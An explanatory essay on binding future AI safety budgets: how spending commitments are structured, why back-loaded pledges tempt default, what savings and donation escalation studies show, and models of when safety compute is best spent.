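# Binding future budgets to safety: spending commitments that rise over time and are hard to reverse

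## What it means to bind a future budget

A spending commitment is a promise by an organisation or government about how much it will spend, and on what, in later budget periods. Governments make such promises about defence, foreign aid and science. AI developers, the companies that train the largest AI models, make them about AI safety, meaning the research, testing and engineering intended to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. The promised sum often rises with time, the payer's revenue or the capability of its models.

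Boards and legislatures mostly write budgets one year at a time, and whoever controls next year's budget can undo this year's promise. That may be a new chief executive, a new parliamentary majority, or the same people who made the promise sincerely but now see a better use for the money. Binding a future budget means arranging things today so that those people cannot drop the payment, or can drop it only with someone else's consent or by accepting a consequence they would rather avoid.

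### The parts of a commitment

To check whether a payer has kept its promise, an outsider needs to know six things. The payer is the body that owes the money. The recipient is the person, organisation or purpose that gets it, and may be a department of the payer itself. The base is the quantity that determines the payment, such as a fixed number of dollars or a share of revenue, research spending or computing capacity. The schedule gives the dates and the amount or share due at each, and may contain an escalator, a rule that raises the payment on set dates, as the payer grows or by some other measure. A trigger is an observable event or measurement that starts or raises a payment. The remedy is what the payer loses if it does not pay.

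A promise can sound firm but be impossible to check because the base it is measured from is not fixed. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, gives an example from the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for postwar Europe. In 1950 the agency in charge announced that it would give larger allotments to countries with especially sound policies and smaller ones to the rest. But it had not set the figures from which it would add or subtract, and it would have to set them by judgment, not by formula. Nobody could have checked afterwards whether a country had received its bonus, so the announcement was hard to believe. The base also determines whether a promise grows with an organisation's resources. OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20% of its compute covered only the capacity it had secured up to then.

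AI policy already uses triggers in "if-then commitments", which Holden Karnofsky describes in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. If a model has capability X, its developer must have safeguards Y in place, and must delay deployment or development if they are missing. A developer can adopt such a rule voluntarily, or a regulator can impose it. A spending trigger has the same if-then form, but requires a payment instead of safeguards.

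The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American companies signed on September 29, 2026, leaves most of the six parts blank. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* lists four undertakings: internal controls on models, an internal team to oversee them, assessments by an outside party, and an independent board committee to receive the reports. Each costs money, but none specifies an amount, so a company could honour the accord with a large safety budget or a very small one. The accord also has no remedy for a breach, since it carries no penalties, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*.

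Three other kinds of statement about future money resemble a spending commitment. One is a target, which a payer can miss without owing anyone anything. Much of what AI developers call commitments is closer to a target. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI*, describes their if-then commitments as often rather vague and explicitly marked as early or preliminary. He defends this on the grounds that the field is young, research could take decades to mature, and companies will learn faster if they publish a rough policy and keep revising it. This is a serious argument against binding the details of safety practice too early, but a weaker one against binding total spending, since a developer can change what it buys without changing how much it spends.

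A forecast is an estimate of what the payer will spend if nothing changes. The US federal version is called the baseline. *A Glossary of Terms Used in the Federal Budget Process* (2005), published by GAO, the audit office of Congress, defines it as an estimate under current laws and policy. For programmes that Congress funds year by year, the baseline takes the latest appropriation and adjusts it for inflation. When such a projection rises, the increase is only a calculation, and no one has committed to spending the money.

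The third lookalike is a law that authorises spending without providing money. An appropriation is the legal permission to spend public money, usually given for one year at a time. In the United States, Congress often first passes a separate law, an authorization of appropriations, which may name a sum for each of several years. The Congressional Budget Office's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations* (2026) explains that such a law gives the appropriations committees guidance on the amount that lawmakers envision. The committees may then provide less, so an authorised rise in science funding does not commit Congress to provide the money. An agency head who honoured the larger figure anyway would break the Antideficiency Act, which, as GAO summarises it, forbids officials to spend or sign contracts ahead of an appropriation unless a law specifically allows it.

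### Why a sincere promise can fail

Say a worker owes money on a credit card, and paying $100 next month would save her from paying $115 the month after, which is the debt plus a late fee. She values a dollar today at its full amount, a dollar one month away at 60 cents and a dollar two months away at 54 cents. Today, the payment costs her the equivalent of $60 and saves her the equivalent of $62.10, so she plans to make it. A month later, the $100 is due immediately and counts in full, while the $115 is still a month away and counts as $69, so she doesn't pay. Her decision changes because the payment is now immediate, even though she has learned nothing new and weighs delay as she did before.

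This is time inconsistency, in which a plan that is best when made is no longer best for the planner when the time comes to act. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, worked out when it arises. In his model, a person at date $\tau$ weights satisfaction at a later date $t$ by $\lambda(t-\tau)$, according to how far away it is. She will carry out her best plan at every later date only if the weights shrink by the same proportion each period, so that $\lambda(t)=k^t$ for some constant $k$. If the worker had valued a dollar one month away at 90 cents and a dollar two months away at 81 cents, she would have compared $90 with $93.15 at the start and $100 with $103.50 a month later, and she would have paid. Strotz thought most people are born with weights that instead fall steeply at first and then flatten out.

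The model assumes one person with one set of weights, so it applies only loosely to a company or a state. Strotz offers an analogy that suits them better. The oldest of several brothers divides the yearly income of an estate. Each brother cares about the others, but not equally, and every year the oldest dies and the next takes over. The brother in charge knows that his successor will divide the money differently. He can put it in an irrevocable trust, or he can give more now to the brothers his successors will favour less. Successive boards and governments are in roughly the same position as these brothers.

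Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that even a policymaker with fixed goals and full regard for the future faces this problem if other people act on what they expect the policymaker to do. In their simplest example, the government wants nobody to build on a flood plain, but would want to protect any houses built there with dams and levees. It announces that it will build no dams. Prospective residents expect it to protect their houses once they are built, so they build, and the government protects them.

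In Kydland and Prescott's two-period version of the argument, a policymaker making the best plan chooses the later policy partly for its effect on what people do earlier. By the second period those people have already acted, so a policymaker who picks the best action available then has no reason to count that effect and picks something else. The two choices match only if people's earlier decisions do not depend on the later policy, or if changes in those decisions do not affect the goal. Kydland and Prescott attribute the problem to the lack of any mechanism that makes later policymakers take the earlier effect into account.

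Promises of safety money are open to this second form of the problem. A developer might announce large payments for years four and five. Researchers then take safety jobs, a university builds a laboratory, and legislators drop a spending mandate they were drafting. By year four, the developer has already received much of the benefit of its promise, and the payment is now mostly a cost. More far-sighted managers would not solve this, although they might worry more about whether anyone will believe their next promise.

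Neither account covers a payer that changes its plan because the facts have changed. Strotz's planner abandons the plan even though everything turns out as expected. A developer that discovers in year three that its safety programme does not work has a real reason to spend differently, and a good commitment would allow it to. But a developer with no such reason can give the same explanation.

### The advantage of giving up an option

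Strotz describes two sensible responses for people who expect to change their minds. They can choose the best plan among those they will follow, which for a payer probably means promising less or paying sooner. Or they can precommit, either by removing the later choice or by arranging a penalty for changing course. One of his everyday examples is the Christmas club, a savings scheme that people join despite its low return because they want the money out of reach.

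Having fewer choices can leave someone better off, as Schelling shows with a house sale. A buyer would pay up to $20,000, and the seller knows this, so the buyer's claim that he will stop at $16,000 persuades nobody. Suppose he now makes an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would then cost him $22,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him. Because the buyer has made paying more a worse option for himself, the seller can reasonably expect him to refuse, and must take $16,000 or lose the sale.

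Schelling applies the same logic to promises. Textbooks list the "right" to be sued among a corporation's privileges. It is useful to the corporation because few would lend to, or sign a contract with, a company they could not take to court. A developer that wants a university to build a laboratory in reliance on money promised for year five benefits from being open to a lawsuit in the same way. If the university could not sue, it may sensibly decline to build.

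The device has two limits. First, Schelling points out that the seller could pay the third person to cancel the bet, so a contract of this kind often only changes who has to be persuaded. A promise made directly to its recipient is weaker still, because the recipient can waive it. An in-house safety team, or an outside laboratory hoping for next year's grant from the same developer, may not insist that the promise be kept. Second, a binding commitment removes the option to change course, which has value. Strotz thought the real puzzle was why people precommit so little. His answer was that they are uncertain what they will want or what opportunities will come up, and will give something up to keep their choices open. A budget for AI safety five years out faces more of that uncertainty than most budgets do.

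### Back-loaded, credible, hard to reverse

A commitment is back-loaded if most of the money falls due late in the schedule. It is credible if an informed outsider expects the payer to keep it when doing so is a burden. It is hard to reverse if cancelling requires another party's consent or a special majority, or if the payer would lose something it has already handed over. People who call a pledge "strong" often mean some mix of these, but a pledge can have any one of them without the other two.

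A chief executive might announce that the company will spend nothing extra on safety for four years, then spend a quarter of its research budget on it in the fifth. If nobody has a claim to the money and nothing happens if it never arrives, the promise is back-loaded but not binding. Strotz gives a personal example of this kind of promise, which begins "I resolve, starting next . . .".

Suppose a developer pays an outside testing firm $5 million every quarter, can stop at a month's notice, and needs the firm's report before each product launch. The payments don't rise and are easy to end, yet an outsider would expect them to continue through a bad year. Schelling held that many agreements survive this way, because future dealings are worth more to each side than what it would gain by cheating once.

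Suppose a start-up with two months of cash signs a contract to pay a university $10 million a year for five years, and only the university can release the start-up. The payments are level and the contract is hard to reverse, but hardly anyone would count on the later payments because the start-up may not have the money. Schelling gives a similar example of a contractor who has no assets to pay damages if he loses in court.

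### A running example

A hypothetical developer illustrates several of the problems discussed below. It spends $10 billion on research and development (R&D) in year one, and that budget grows by 50% a year. It promises to spend a rising share of the budget on safety: 5% in the first year, then 10%, 15%, 20% and 25%. The last column shows the yearly payments under a constant share of 18.8%, which gives the same five-year total.

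| Year | R&D budget ($bn) | Promised share | Payment ($bn) | Payment at a level 18.8% ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 5% | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 15.0 | 10% | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 22.5 | 15% | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 33.75 | 20% | 6.75 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 50.6 | 25% | 12.7 | 9.5 |
| Total | 131.9 | | 24.8 | 24.8 |

Of the $24.8 billion, 78% falls in the last two years, more because the budget grows than because the share rises. Five equal payments would put 40% of the money in those years. A fixed share of a budget growing at this pace would put 64% there, and the rising share adds the remaining 14 percentage points. Between year one and year five, the payment grows about 25-fold, roughly five-fold from the share and five-fold from the budget. The last payment is larger than the company's whole R&D budget at the time of the promise.

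The developer has promised a share of its budget, not a fixed sum. If the budget grew by 20% a year instead of 50%, the same five percentages would come to about $12.5 billion, half as much, and the developer would still have kept its promise.

The promise currently specifies who pays, the base used to calculate payments, and a schedule. The money goes to "safety", which the developer will define, and only the passage of time triggers payments. The promise provides no remedy if the developer defaults. At the start of year four, the developer will have paid $5.4 billion and will still owe $19.4 billion. By defaulting then, it would gain the present value of the remaining payments, minus whatever it would have spent on safety anyway.

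## Why the payments are placed late, and when they should not be

When to commit and when to spend are separate decisions. A payer could sign a contract today that pays out next month or in year five, or it could commit to nothing and set the amount each year. The main reason to commit early is that researchers, legislators and others act on what they expect the payer to do, so a promise has to reach them before they act. When to spend depends on what the money can buy at each date. The developer in the running example commits now to a share that rises from 5% to 25%, but it could have committed just as early to a constant 18.8% or to a share that starts at 30% and falls.

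### Reasons to pay later

The payer is usually richer later. A payment of $1 billion is 10% of the example developer's R&D budget in year one but 2% in year five, so the projects it displaces are probably less valuable later. Growth models by Jones and by Aschenbrenner, summarised in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), give a similar result for whole societies. In these models, a society that grows richer shifts research towards safety if extra consumption loses its value fast enough.

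The payer also knows more later. The further off a danger is, the harder it is to tell which work will help against it. Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written about the timing of work on existential risk, calls this problem nearsightedness. Some of the research a developer pays for in year one will address problems that never come up or study a kind of model that nobody uses by year five.

Tools may also improve. If AI systems can write the code and run the experiments for a safety project, a dollar in year five could buy several times as much research as a dollar now. This is potentially the strongest reason to wait, but the gain has to outweigh the danger that passes in the meantime. Safety research is worth roughly its effect on risk multiplied by the danger still ahead when it is finished. If a tenth of the remaining danger passes in a year, waiting that year is worthwhile only if the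 same money then buys over 11% more research. If half of it passes, the money has to buy twice as much.

People also agree to a sacrifice more readily when it lies in the future, which helps explain why so many schedules are back-loaded. This doesn't show that late spending does more good.

### What savers and donors did

The best-known evidence comes from retirement saving. *Save More Tomorrow* (Thaler and Benartzi, 2004) proposed a plan in which employees who save too little commit in advance to putting part of their future pay rises into a retirement account. Three companies adopted it. At the first, participants' average savings rate rose from 3.5% to 13.6% over 40 months, according to *Give More Tomorrow* (Breman, 2006).

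These are large increases, but nobody assigned employees to the plan at random, so part of the difference may come from who chose to join. The plan also combined postponing the cost with taking the money out of pay rises, so participants never saw their pay fall. *Save More Later* (2017) notes that for retirement saving, researchers had not explicitly tested the benefit of choosing in advance.

Breman's experiment isolated the effect of delay. In autumn 2005, a telemarketing company phoned people who already gave monthly to Diakonia, a Swedish charity, and asked them to give more. Donors were randomly assigned to one of two scripts, which differed only in when the increase would start. Callers reached 553 donors with the script that asked for more from the next payment, in late November, and 581 with the script that asked for more from late January. The average increase was 32% higher in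 the group with the two-month delay, or 19% higher counting only donors who agreed to an increase.

*Give more tomorrow* (Breman, 2011) reports two field trials in which donors committed to increase their donations immediately, after one month or after two. In both trials, the increases were larger when donors committed to a later start, and the effect lasted. A year later, 96.6% of donors were still giving, and cancellation rates were nearly the same for those who had started at once (3.6%) and those who had waited (3.3%).

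Breman explains the result with a model in which a donor enjoys feeling generous when she agrees to give, even if she pays later. She multiplies the value of everything beyond the present by $\beta$, which is below 1 if she favours the present, and discounts each period of delay by an ordinary factor $\delta$. If the gift is small compared with her income, postponing payment by one period multiplies it by about $1/(\beta\delta)$ in the model. With $\beta=0.8$ and $\delta$ close to 1 over a two-month delay, she gives 25% more. A company that announces a safety budget is in a similar position, since it receives praise on the day of the announcement but pays years later.

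A company may keep a five-year promise less reliably than Diakonia's donors kept theirs. The donors' delay was only two months, and the charity already had their bank details, so they went on paying unless they phoned the charity or the bank to stop. In most organisations, inaction would stop the payments, because somebody has to approve next year's budget before any money moves.

*Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) studied nine American workplace retirement plans, or 401(k)s, at firms that introduced automatic features between 2005 and 2011. These included automatic escalation, which raises an employee's savings rate on set dates unless she opts out. After allowing for what employees did, the study found that automatic escalation raised long-run saving by only 0.3% of income. Only 40% of employees with escalation as their default took the first increase, and more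 opted out later. Many changed jobs, and those who left often withdrew much of their savings.

The Center for Retirement Research's *Savings Boost from Auto-Enrollment Wanes Over Time* shows how much these exits matter. At firms that already enrolled new employees automatically and later added escalation, replacing optimistic assumptions with actual behaviour cut the estimated gain from 1.8% of income to 0.3%. At firms that introduced both features together, the gain fell from 3.5% to 0.8%.

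The two savings studies are compatible. Thaler and Benartzi's figure covers 40 months for people who chose to join a plan, while Choi and colleagues include everyone given escalation by default and also count what they did after leaving. A corporate safety budget has some features of each. Its managers choose it, as the savers in the first study chose their plan, but over five years many of those managers leave, and their successors inherit a schedule they didn't choose. When judging a back-loaded pledge, I would therefore count the last scheduled increases at less than their stated value.

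Some people may also like a delayed promise because they can still back out. In two experiments with real donations, Andreoni and Serra-Garcia (2016) found donors who changed their choices over time and wanted flexibility more than commitment. A substantial minority were instead tempted to give.

### Reasons to spend early

Safety knowledge gained early can protect everything that comes after it. A developer can use a method for detecting deception on every model it trains after researchers find the method, so finding it in year five instead of year one leaves four years of models without it.

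Research also needs lead time, which is much of Ord's argument. Besides nearsightedness, he considers four effects that mostly favour early work. Course setting means choosing a direction while it is still easy to change. Self-improvement means building skills that researchers keep using. Growth means recruiting people who will do more of the work later. Serial depth is the number of steps that must happen one after another. It limits how far later funding can make up for a late start, since ten teams working for one year can't always replace one team working for ten years. Ord concludes that people working on existential risk should put more effort into course setting, self-improvement and growth over the next decade.

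This supports early spending on people and institutions more than early spending on everything. But the distinction may matter less than it seems. In the running example, the developer's safety payment triples in year two and nearly doubles in year five, to $12.7 billion. The company may have no good way to spend that last payment unless somebody has trained researchers and built laboratories beforehand.

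Uncertainty about dates strengthens the case against late payments. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that nobody knows when AI will begin to transform the world, and that this should shape the whole portfolio of work. Suppose the developer's safety money stops being useful at the end of one of the five years, either because a catastrophe has happened or because the danger has passed, and each year is equally likely. On average, the rising schedule would have paid $9.0 billion by then and the level share $11.1 billion, although both total $24.8 billion over the five years. If the cut-off came after year two, the rising schedule would have paid $2.0 billion and the level share $4.7 billion.

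Better tools could reverse this result. With the same five equally likely dates, the rising schedule buys more useful research than the level one if each dollar spent on safety work becomes at least 55% more productive every year, which makes it nearly six times as productive in year five as in year one. The calculation ignores lead time. It also assumes that doubling a year's budget doubles its results, which favors a schedule with one very large final payment.

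### A model of safety compute over time

Gan works out the timing question in more detail for computing capacity. In his model, a developer divides its compute between serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and research that makes them safer. In the reference case, which he calls full speed, 45% goes to customers, 50% to capability research and 5% to safety research.

The model covers an 18-month takeoff, from when AI can fully automate software engineering to when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The developer's total compute doubles every six months, so it is eight times as large at the end. At full speed, the chance of a catastrophe (a permanent loss of human control over AI) is 75%. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, and presents his results as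 consequences of the judgments in that example.

Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge $S$, and the danger in any month is

$$\lambda = \left[h(F) + k(F)\,\dot F\right]e^{-S}.$$

Here $F$ is the capability of the best model, and $\dot F$ is how fast it is rising. $h$ is the danger of each month spent at that capability, and $k$ is the danger of each further gain. Both shrink as knowledge $S$ grows, and adding $\log 2$ (about 0.69) to $S$ halves all later danger. At the reference share, half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, and the rest rises with the square root of the safety share. Doubling the share from 5% to 10% therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

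A regulator can move compute from customers to safety, up to a limit on the services that customers lose. The main limit is 11.5% of what they would have received during the takeoff period. The value of these services also rises with the square root of compute, so customers who lose 11.5% of it keep about 78% of their compute ($0.885^2$). Their share of compute drops from 45% to 35.2%, and the safety share rises from 5% to 14.8%. Customers lose the same 11.5% under each of the three alternatives to full speed below.

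| Rule | Safety share of compute | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5% | 75.0% |
| Constant share | 14.8% | 57.7% |
| One change | 25.8%, then 5% | 52.1% |
| Twelve steps | From over a third down to 5% | 51.0% |

The rule that changes the share only once captures most of the benefit of front-loading. On the model's timetable, the share drops to 5% after about 12 months. By then, the remaining danger is about a quarter lower under the front-loaded rule than under the constant share. Three quarters of the danger at full speed lies in the second half of capability development. The front-loaded rule also uses slightly less safety compute in total over the 18 months.

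Early safety work is cheap in this model because customers have less to lose. Total compute is still small and the models are worse, so taking a given slice of customers' share costs over eight times as much at the end of the period as at the start. For a developer following the best plan, the ratio of the safety share $s$ to the customer share $i$ changes as follows:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{s}{i} = 2\,\frac{d\log\sigma}{dt} - 2\,\frac{\lambda}{A} - (G-2r) - \mu\dot F.$$

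If the productivity of safety research, $\sigma$, is constant, the first term is zero and all the other terms lower the ratio. $A$ is the danger still ahead, so $\lambda/A$ is the rate at which that danger declines, reducing the value of new knowledge. $G$ is the growth of compute, $r$ is the discount rate, and $\mu\dot F$ reflects the rising quality of what customers receive. Compute growth and discounting alone lower the ratio by about 10.5% a month.

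For the ratio to rise instead, safety research has to become more productive quickly. If its productivity rises with capability, it must increase more than 3.16-fold over the takeoff period, so a threefold increase can't reverse the result at any date. The threshold is the square root of ten because model quality rises tenfold and its value to customers grows with its square root. Even a larger increase may not be enough, because productivity also has to outpace compute growth and make up for the shrinking amount of danger ahead.

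The growth models that favour later safety spending differ from Gan's. He gives customer services the same weight at every date, whereas in those models extra consumption loses value as people get richer. He assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period. In his model, safety learning depends on the share of compute spent on safety, so a developer with eight times as much compute learns no faster from the same 5%. If the part of safety research that uses compute instead grew with the square root of total compute, the compute-growth terms would cancel out. Knowledge in his baseline also never goes out of date, so it leaves out part of what Ord means by nearsightedness.

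Extra safety compute doesn't all have to come from customers. Taking it from capability research delays more capable models, which gives safety knowledge time to build up but also makes customers wait for better services. Gan finds that customers are the better source if they could use most of the compute that capability research frees up when the takeoff period ends. The threshold is a customer share of 63.5% after that point. The answer changes if capability research starts with more than 64% of compute, because slowing it then causes less delay. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 show that at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, although that figure includes free users and internal use. Gan concludes from those accounts that extra safety compute should come from capability research.

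### Committing before the facts are in

A regulator might prefer to wait before fixing any share because safety research is so uncertain. Gan tests this with 13 versions of how safety research could work, varying its productivity, how well its knowledge carries over to stronger models, and whether it also makes models more capable. The regulator has to choose one constant split in advance, and Gan compares the result with the best constant split for someone who knows which version is true.

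In the ten versions where safety work does not advance capability, choosing a split without knowing which version is true adds at most 0.15 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe at the 11.5% limit. The increase is this small because the regulator knows in advance what each split will cost customers, and the ranking of the affordable splits hardly changes between versions. This supports committing early, at least to a total share. It gives less support for committing to a detailed schedule, because the test covers only constant shares.

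Ignorance causes a larger loss if safety work also advances capability. Better models then arrive sooner, so customers give up less for a given safety share than the regulator expected, and an informed regulator would have chosen more safety. The worst loss is 5.9 points, when customers can use all the freed compute. The risk can be high even when the loss from ignorance is small. If danger continues after the takeoff period, the same fixed split leaves a 99% chance of catastrophe.

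Gan lists several limits. The danger functions are assumptions within a single scenario, and customer services are measured by an index, so the model can't show who bears the cost in money. It includes only one regulated developer, which has no aims of its own, and represents rivals only by a 12-month cap on delay. It also assumes that total compute grows at the same rate whatever the rules are. Gan searched only certain kinds of rules and can't guarantee that he found the best ones. He did not compare this kind of regulation with others, such as a ceiling on risk. The percentages are also sensitive to the assumed chance of catastrophe at full speed. If it is 25%, the twelve-step rule lowers it to about 14%. The advantage of acting early seems more robust than any of these figures, as long as safety productivity does not rise too fast.

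### The argument that late time is worth more

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* draws a different conclusion about timing from the same worked example. It proposes ways for the US government to slow the development of the most capable AI models, including minimum shares of compute for customers and for safety. The paper objects to one feature of its own proposal, which is that giving capability research a small, constant share of compute adds most of the extra time while models are still relatively weak. It favors adding that time later, when moving too fast is more dangerous and smarter AI systems can help with alignment and governance.

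Part of the difference is that the AI Futures Project discusses months of delay, while Gan's main result concerns how much compute goes to safety when the timetable stays the same. But they also disagree about delay. In Gan's model, the rules that slow capability research mostly slow it at the start. An early delay pushes back every later step, so safety knowledge has longer to build up before each one, and the extra months of exposure come at levels where the danger is still low. A late delay helps only with the remaining steps and adds exposure at the most dangerous levels.

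The disagreement depends largely on how much more productive safety research becomes as models improve. Gan's baseline holds this productivity constant. The AI Futures Project expects capable AI to do valuable safety work, but gives no figure for how valuable. Gan's result stands if a month of research near the end is worth twice a month at the start, but the AI Futures Project's position looks much better if it is worth ten times as much. Gan notes that a test would have to measure how much particular safety work reduces assessed danger. Paper counts and benchmark scores cannot settle the question.

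A payer can put different parts of its budget on different schedules. The AI Futures Project points out that some safety agendas need compute ahead of time, for the underlying science, while others need it when models are running, for instance to monitor them. Research money can come early, and monitoring money can rise with the number and capability of the models in use. A steeply rising schedule, like the one in the running example, fits monitoring better than research.

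The AI Futures Project also gives reasons to start early that have little to do with research productivity. Its members' median estimates for when AI will fully automate software engineering range from 2027 to 2030, and they recommend piloting a safety share of roughly 5–20% before then. A pilot would teach auditors and companies how to run such a rule and would set a precedent. They also worry that a government that plans to wait for this milestone may never act. It could change its mind, or more dangerous milestones could pass before people agree that the first one has arrived.

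## When a promise to pay later will be kept

A purely self-interested payer keeps a promise as long as breaking it would cost more than it saves. The payer can reconsider whenever a payment falls due, so this must be true on every payment date, not only on the day of the announcement.

### The condition

The gain from default is the present value of the remaining payments, minus what the payer would spend on the same purpose anyway. Let $P_s$ be the promised payment at date $s$, $N_s$ what the payer would spend without the promise, $r$ the yearly discount rate and $T$ the date of the last payment. At date $t$ the gain is

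$$G_t=\sum_{s=t}^{T}\frac{P_s-N_s}{(1+r)^{s-t}},$$

and the payer keeps its promise if

$$G_t\;\le\;R_t+L_t+S_t+K_t.$$

The right-hand side is the cost of default. $R_t$ is lost reputation, the money the payer loses because customers, investors, job applicants or lawmakers trust it less. $L_t$ is legal penalties, such as fines and damages. $S_t$ is forfeited security, such as money in an escrow account. $K_t$ is lost cooperation, the value of future dealings that the recipient or the other parties to the agreement would call off. All four are expected values, so a one-in-ten chance of a $10 billion fine counts as $1 billion, and a default that nobody notices adds nothing to $R_t$.

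The formula assumes that a payer who defaults stops paying altogether. Tomz and Wright (2008), who study governments that default on foreign loans or seize foreign investments, likewise describe the gain from a complete default as all the remaining interest and principal. The formula also leaves out conscience. Some managers will keep a costly promise because they gave their word, but an outsider can't easily tell how many payments they will make for that reason.

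### The gain from default in the running example

Suppose the developer in the running example would spend 5% of its R&D budget on safety even without a promise, pays at the start of each year, and discounts at 10%. The table shows the extra payment the promise requires each year, beyond that 5%, and how much the developer would gain by defaulting just before making it.

| Year | Extra payment, rising schedule ($bn) | Gain from default, rising schedule ($bn) | Extra payment, level 18.8% ($bn) | Gain from default, level 18.8% ($bn) |
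|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 13.3 | 1.4 | 14.1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 14.6 | 2.1 | 14.0 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 15.2 | 3.1 | 13.1 |
| 4 | 5.1 | 14.3 | 4.7 | 11.0 |
| 5 | 10.1 | 10.1 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

On the level schedule, the gain falls every year. On the rising schedule, it grows for two years after signing. Each payment the developer makes reduces what it still owes, but the payments that remain are then a year closer and count for 10% more. Writing $x_t$ for the extra payment,

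$$G_{t+1}=(1+r)(G_t-x_t).$$

With a 10% discount rate, the gain rises whenever the extra payment is less than one-eleventh of the gain. The extra payment in year one is zero, so the gain rises by the full 10%. The gain rises again in year two because the extra payment is $0.75 billion, less than the $1.3 billion that would hold the gain steady.

Suppose default would cost this developer $15 billion at any date. It signs the rising schedule sincerely, because breaking the promise would then save only $13.3 billion. In year two it still prefers to pay, but in year three default would save $15.2 billion, so it stops, even though it has learned nothing new and its managers have the same goals. By then it has spent only $0.75 billion more than it would have without the promise, out of the extra $18.2 billion it announced. An outsider who knew these figures could have worked this out on the day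 of the announcement, and would have counted on only the $0.75 billion.

The level schedule is harder to sign, because the gain from default starts at $14.1 billion, its highest point. A developer willing to keep the level promise on the first day will therefore keep it to the end, provided the cost of default doesn't fall faster than the gain. A developer with a default cost of $13.5 billion could sincerely sign the rising schedule but not the level one, and would break the rising schedule in year two.

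In the equation, the gain from default never grows faster than the 10% discount rate, so a rising schedule worth keeping at signing stays worth keeping if the cost of default grows at least that fast. That cost may grow fast enough for a company whose business is expanding, because it has more to lose each year, but not if the only penalty is a fine fixed in dollars.

The gain from default depends heavily on the assumed growth rate and discount rate. If the R&D budget doubled every year instead of growing by 50%, the gain in year three would be $41.4 billion, so a promise stated as a share of the budget becomes more tempting to break when the company does well. Tomz and Wright see the same pattern in governments, which are most tempted by opportunistic seizures in booms, when payments to investors would be highest. They contrast this with default out of desperation, and argue that the balance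 between the two depends on political leaders' tolerance for risk. An impatient payer finds a back-loaded promise especially cheap to make, but the temptation to break it grows over time. At a 30% discount rate, the gain from default starts at only $7.8 billion and rises by two-thirds, to $12.9 billion in year four.

### Why economists recommend delay, and for whom

A well-known result in contract theory seems to favour late payment. Some agreements are not upheld by any court and last only because each side gains more by continuing than by cheating. The best of these self-enforcing agreements often delay the reward of whichever party is tempted to leave.

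Thomas and Worrall (1990), in *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation*, model a company that invests in a foreign country every year. The host government can seize the year's output without legal consequence, but the company then never invests again. The company can therefore safely produce output worth no more than the government's future income from the arrangement.

Suppose the company promises the government about $9.1 million at the start of every year, forever. At a 10% discount rate, that income is worth $100 million on any date, so output can never safely exceed $100 million. If the company instead pays nothing in the first two years and $11 million a year from then on, the promise is worth the same $100 million at the outset, but $110 million a year later and $121 million after two years. The government has more to lose each year, so the company can invest more each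 year without tempting it. Thomas and Worrall show that investment in their model starts too low and rises over time, either to the efficient level or until the government takes all the expected profit.

Ray (2002), in *The Time Structure of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, proves a much more general version. One of his examples is a worker who can take his pay and then do no work. If $w_t$ is his pay, $e(h_t)$ the burden of working $h_t$ hours, $\delta$ the weight he gives to next year relative to this one, and $v$ the yearly value of his life after losing the job, he works as agreed when

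$$\sum_{s=t}^{\infty}\delta^{s-t}\,[w_s-e(h_s)]\;\ge\;w_t+\frac{\delta v}{1-\delta}.$$

The left side is the value of staying, and the right side is the value of taking this year's pay and leaving. Higher pay in later years raises the value of staying today but not the value of leaving, so the employer can ask for more work now. If each year's pay must at least cover the burden of that year's work, the worker at first puts in longer and longer hours for almost no net benefit. After that phase, he permanently receives everything he produces. Ray shows that every efficient agreement of this kind reaches, in finite time, the terms that are best for the party tempted to break it. How long this takes depends on bargaining power, and there is no delay if the worker holds all of it.

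A developer that promises safety money for years four and five is the party tempted to break the agreement, but it is also the one that pays. It gets goodwill, recruits and perhaps lighter regulation before the money is due. The host government's future income and the developer's unpaid balance both grow at the discount rate while no money changes hands, which gives the government a growing reason to stay and the developer a growing reason to leave. Applied to the developer, the theory implies that payments should come early and the reward late. For instance, a government might offer a valuable contract only to companies that have already funded safety work for several years.

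A university or research group waiting for deferred money is in the position of Ray's senior workers. By the time the permanent phase arrives, the employer makes no profit from these workers and would like to replace them with newcomers on worse terms. Ray finds that if replacing them is free, only agreements with constant terms survive. Delayed rewards become possible again if replacement is expensive, or if prospective recruits can see how the employer treated their predecessors. A developer with many grant applicants and little scrutiny meets neither condition.

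Both sides may be untrustworthy. *Dynamic relational contracts under complete information* (Thomas and Worrall, 2018) extends the result to two partners who both invest and can both grab part of the proceeds. If neither is averse to risk and neither's consumption can fall below zero, the partner more tempted to leave may at first consume nothing and invest more than is efficient. The terms then move in that partner's favour. This again suggests that an untrusted developer should contribute heavily at the start.

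### Repeated dealing

A developer that will need the same university next year has a reason to pay it this year, but that reason may disappear at the end of the schedule. Thomas and Worrall point out that in a single period, or a known final one, a host government would certainly seize a company's output, and that the company, foreseeing this, would not invest. In the running example, the last payment is also the largest, at $12.7 billion. Once it is due, the recipients have no later instalment to protect, so only dealings outside the schedule can deter default.

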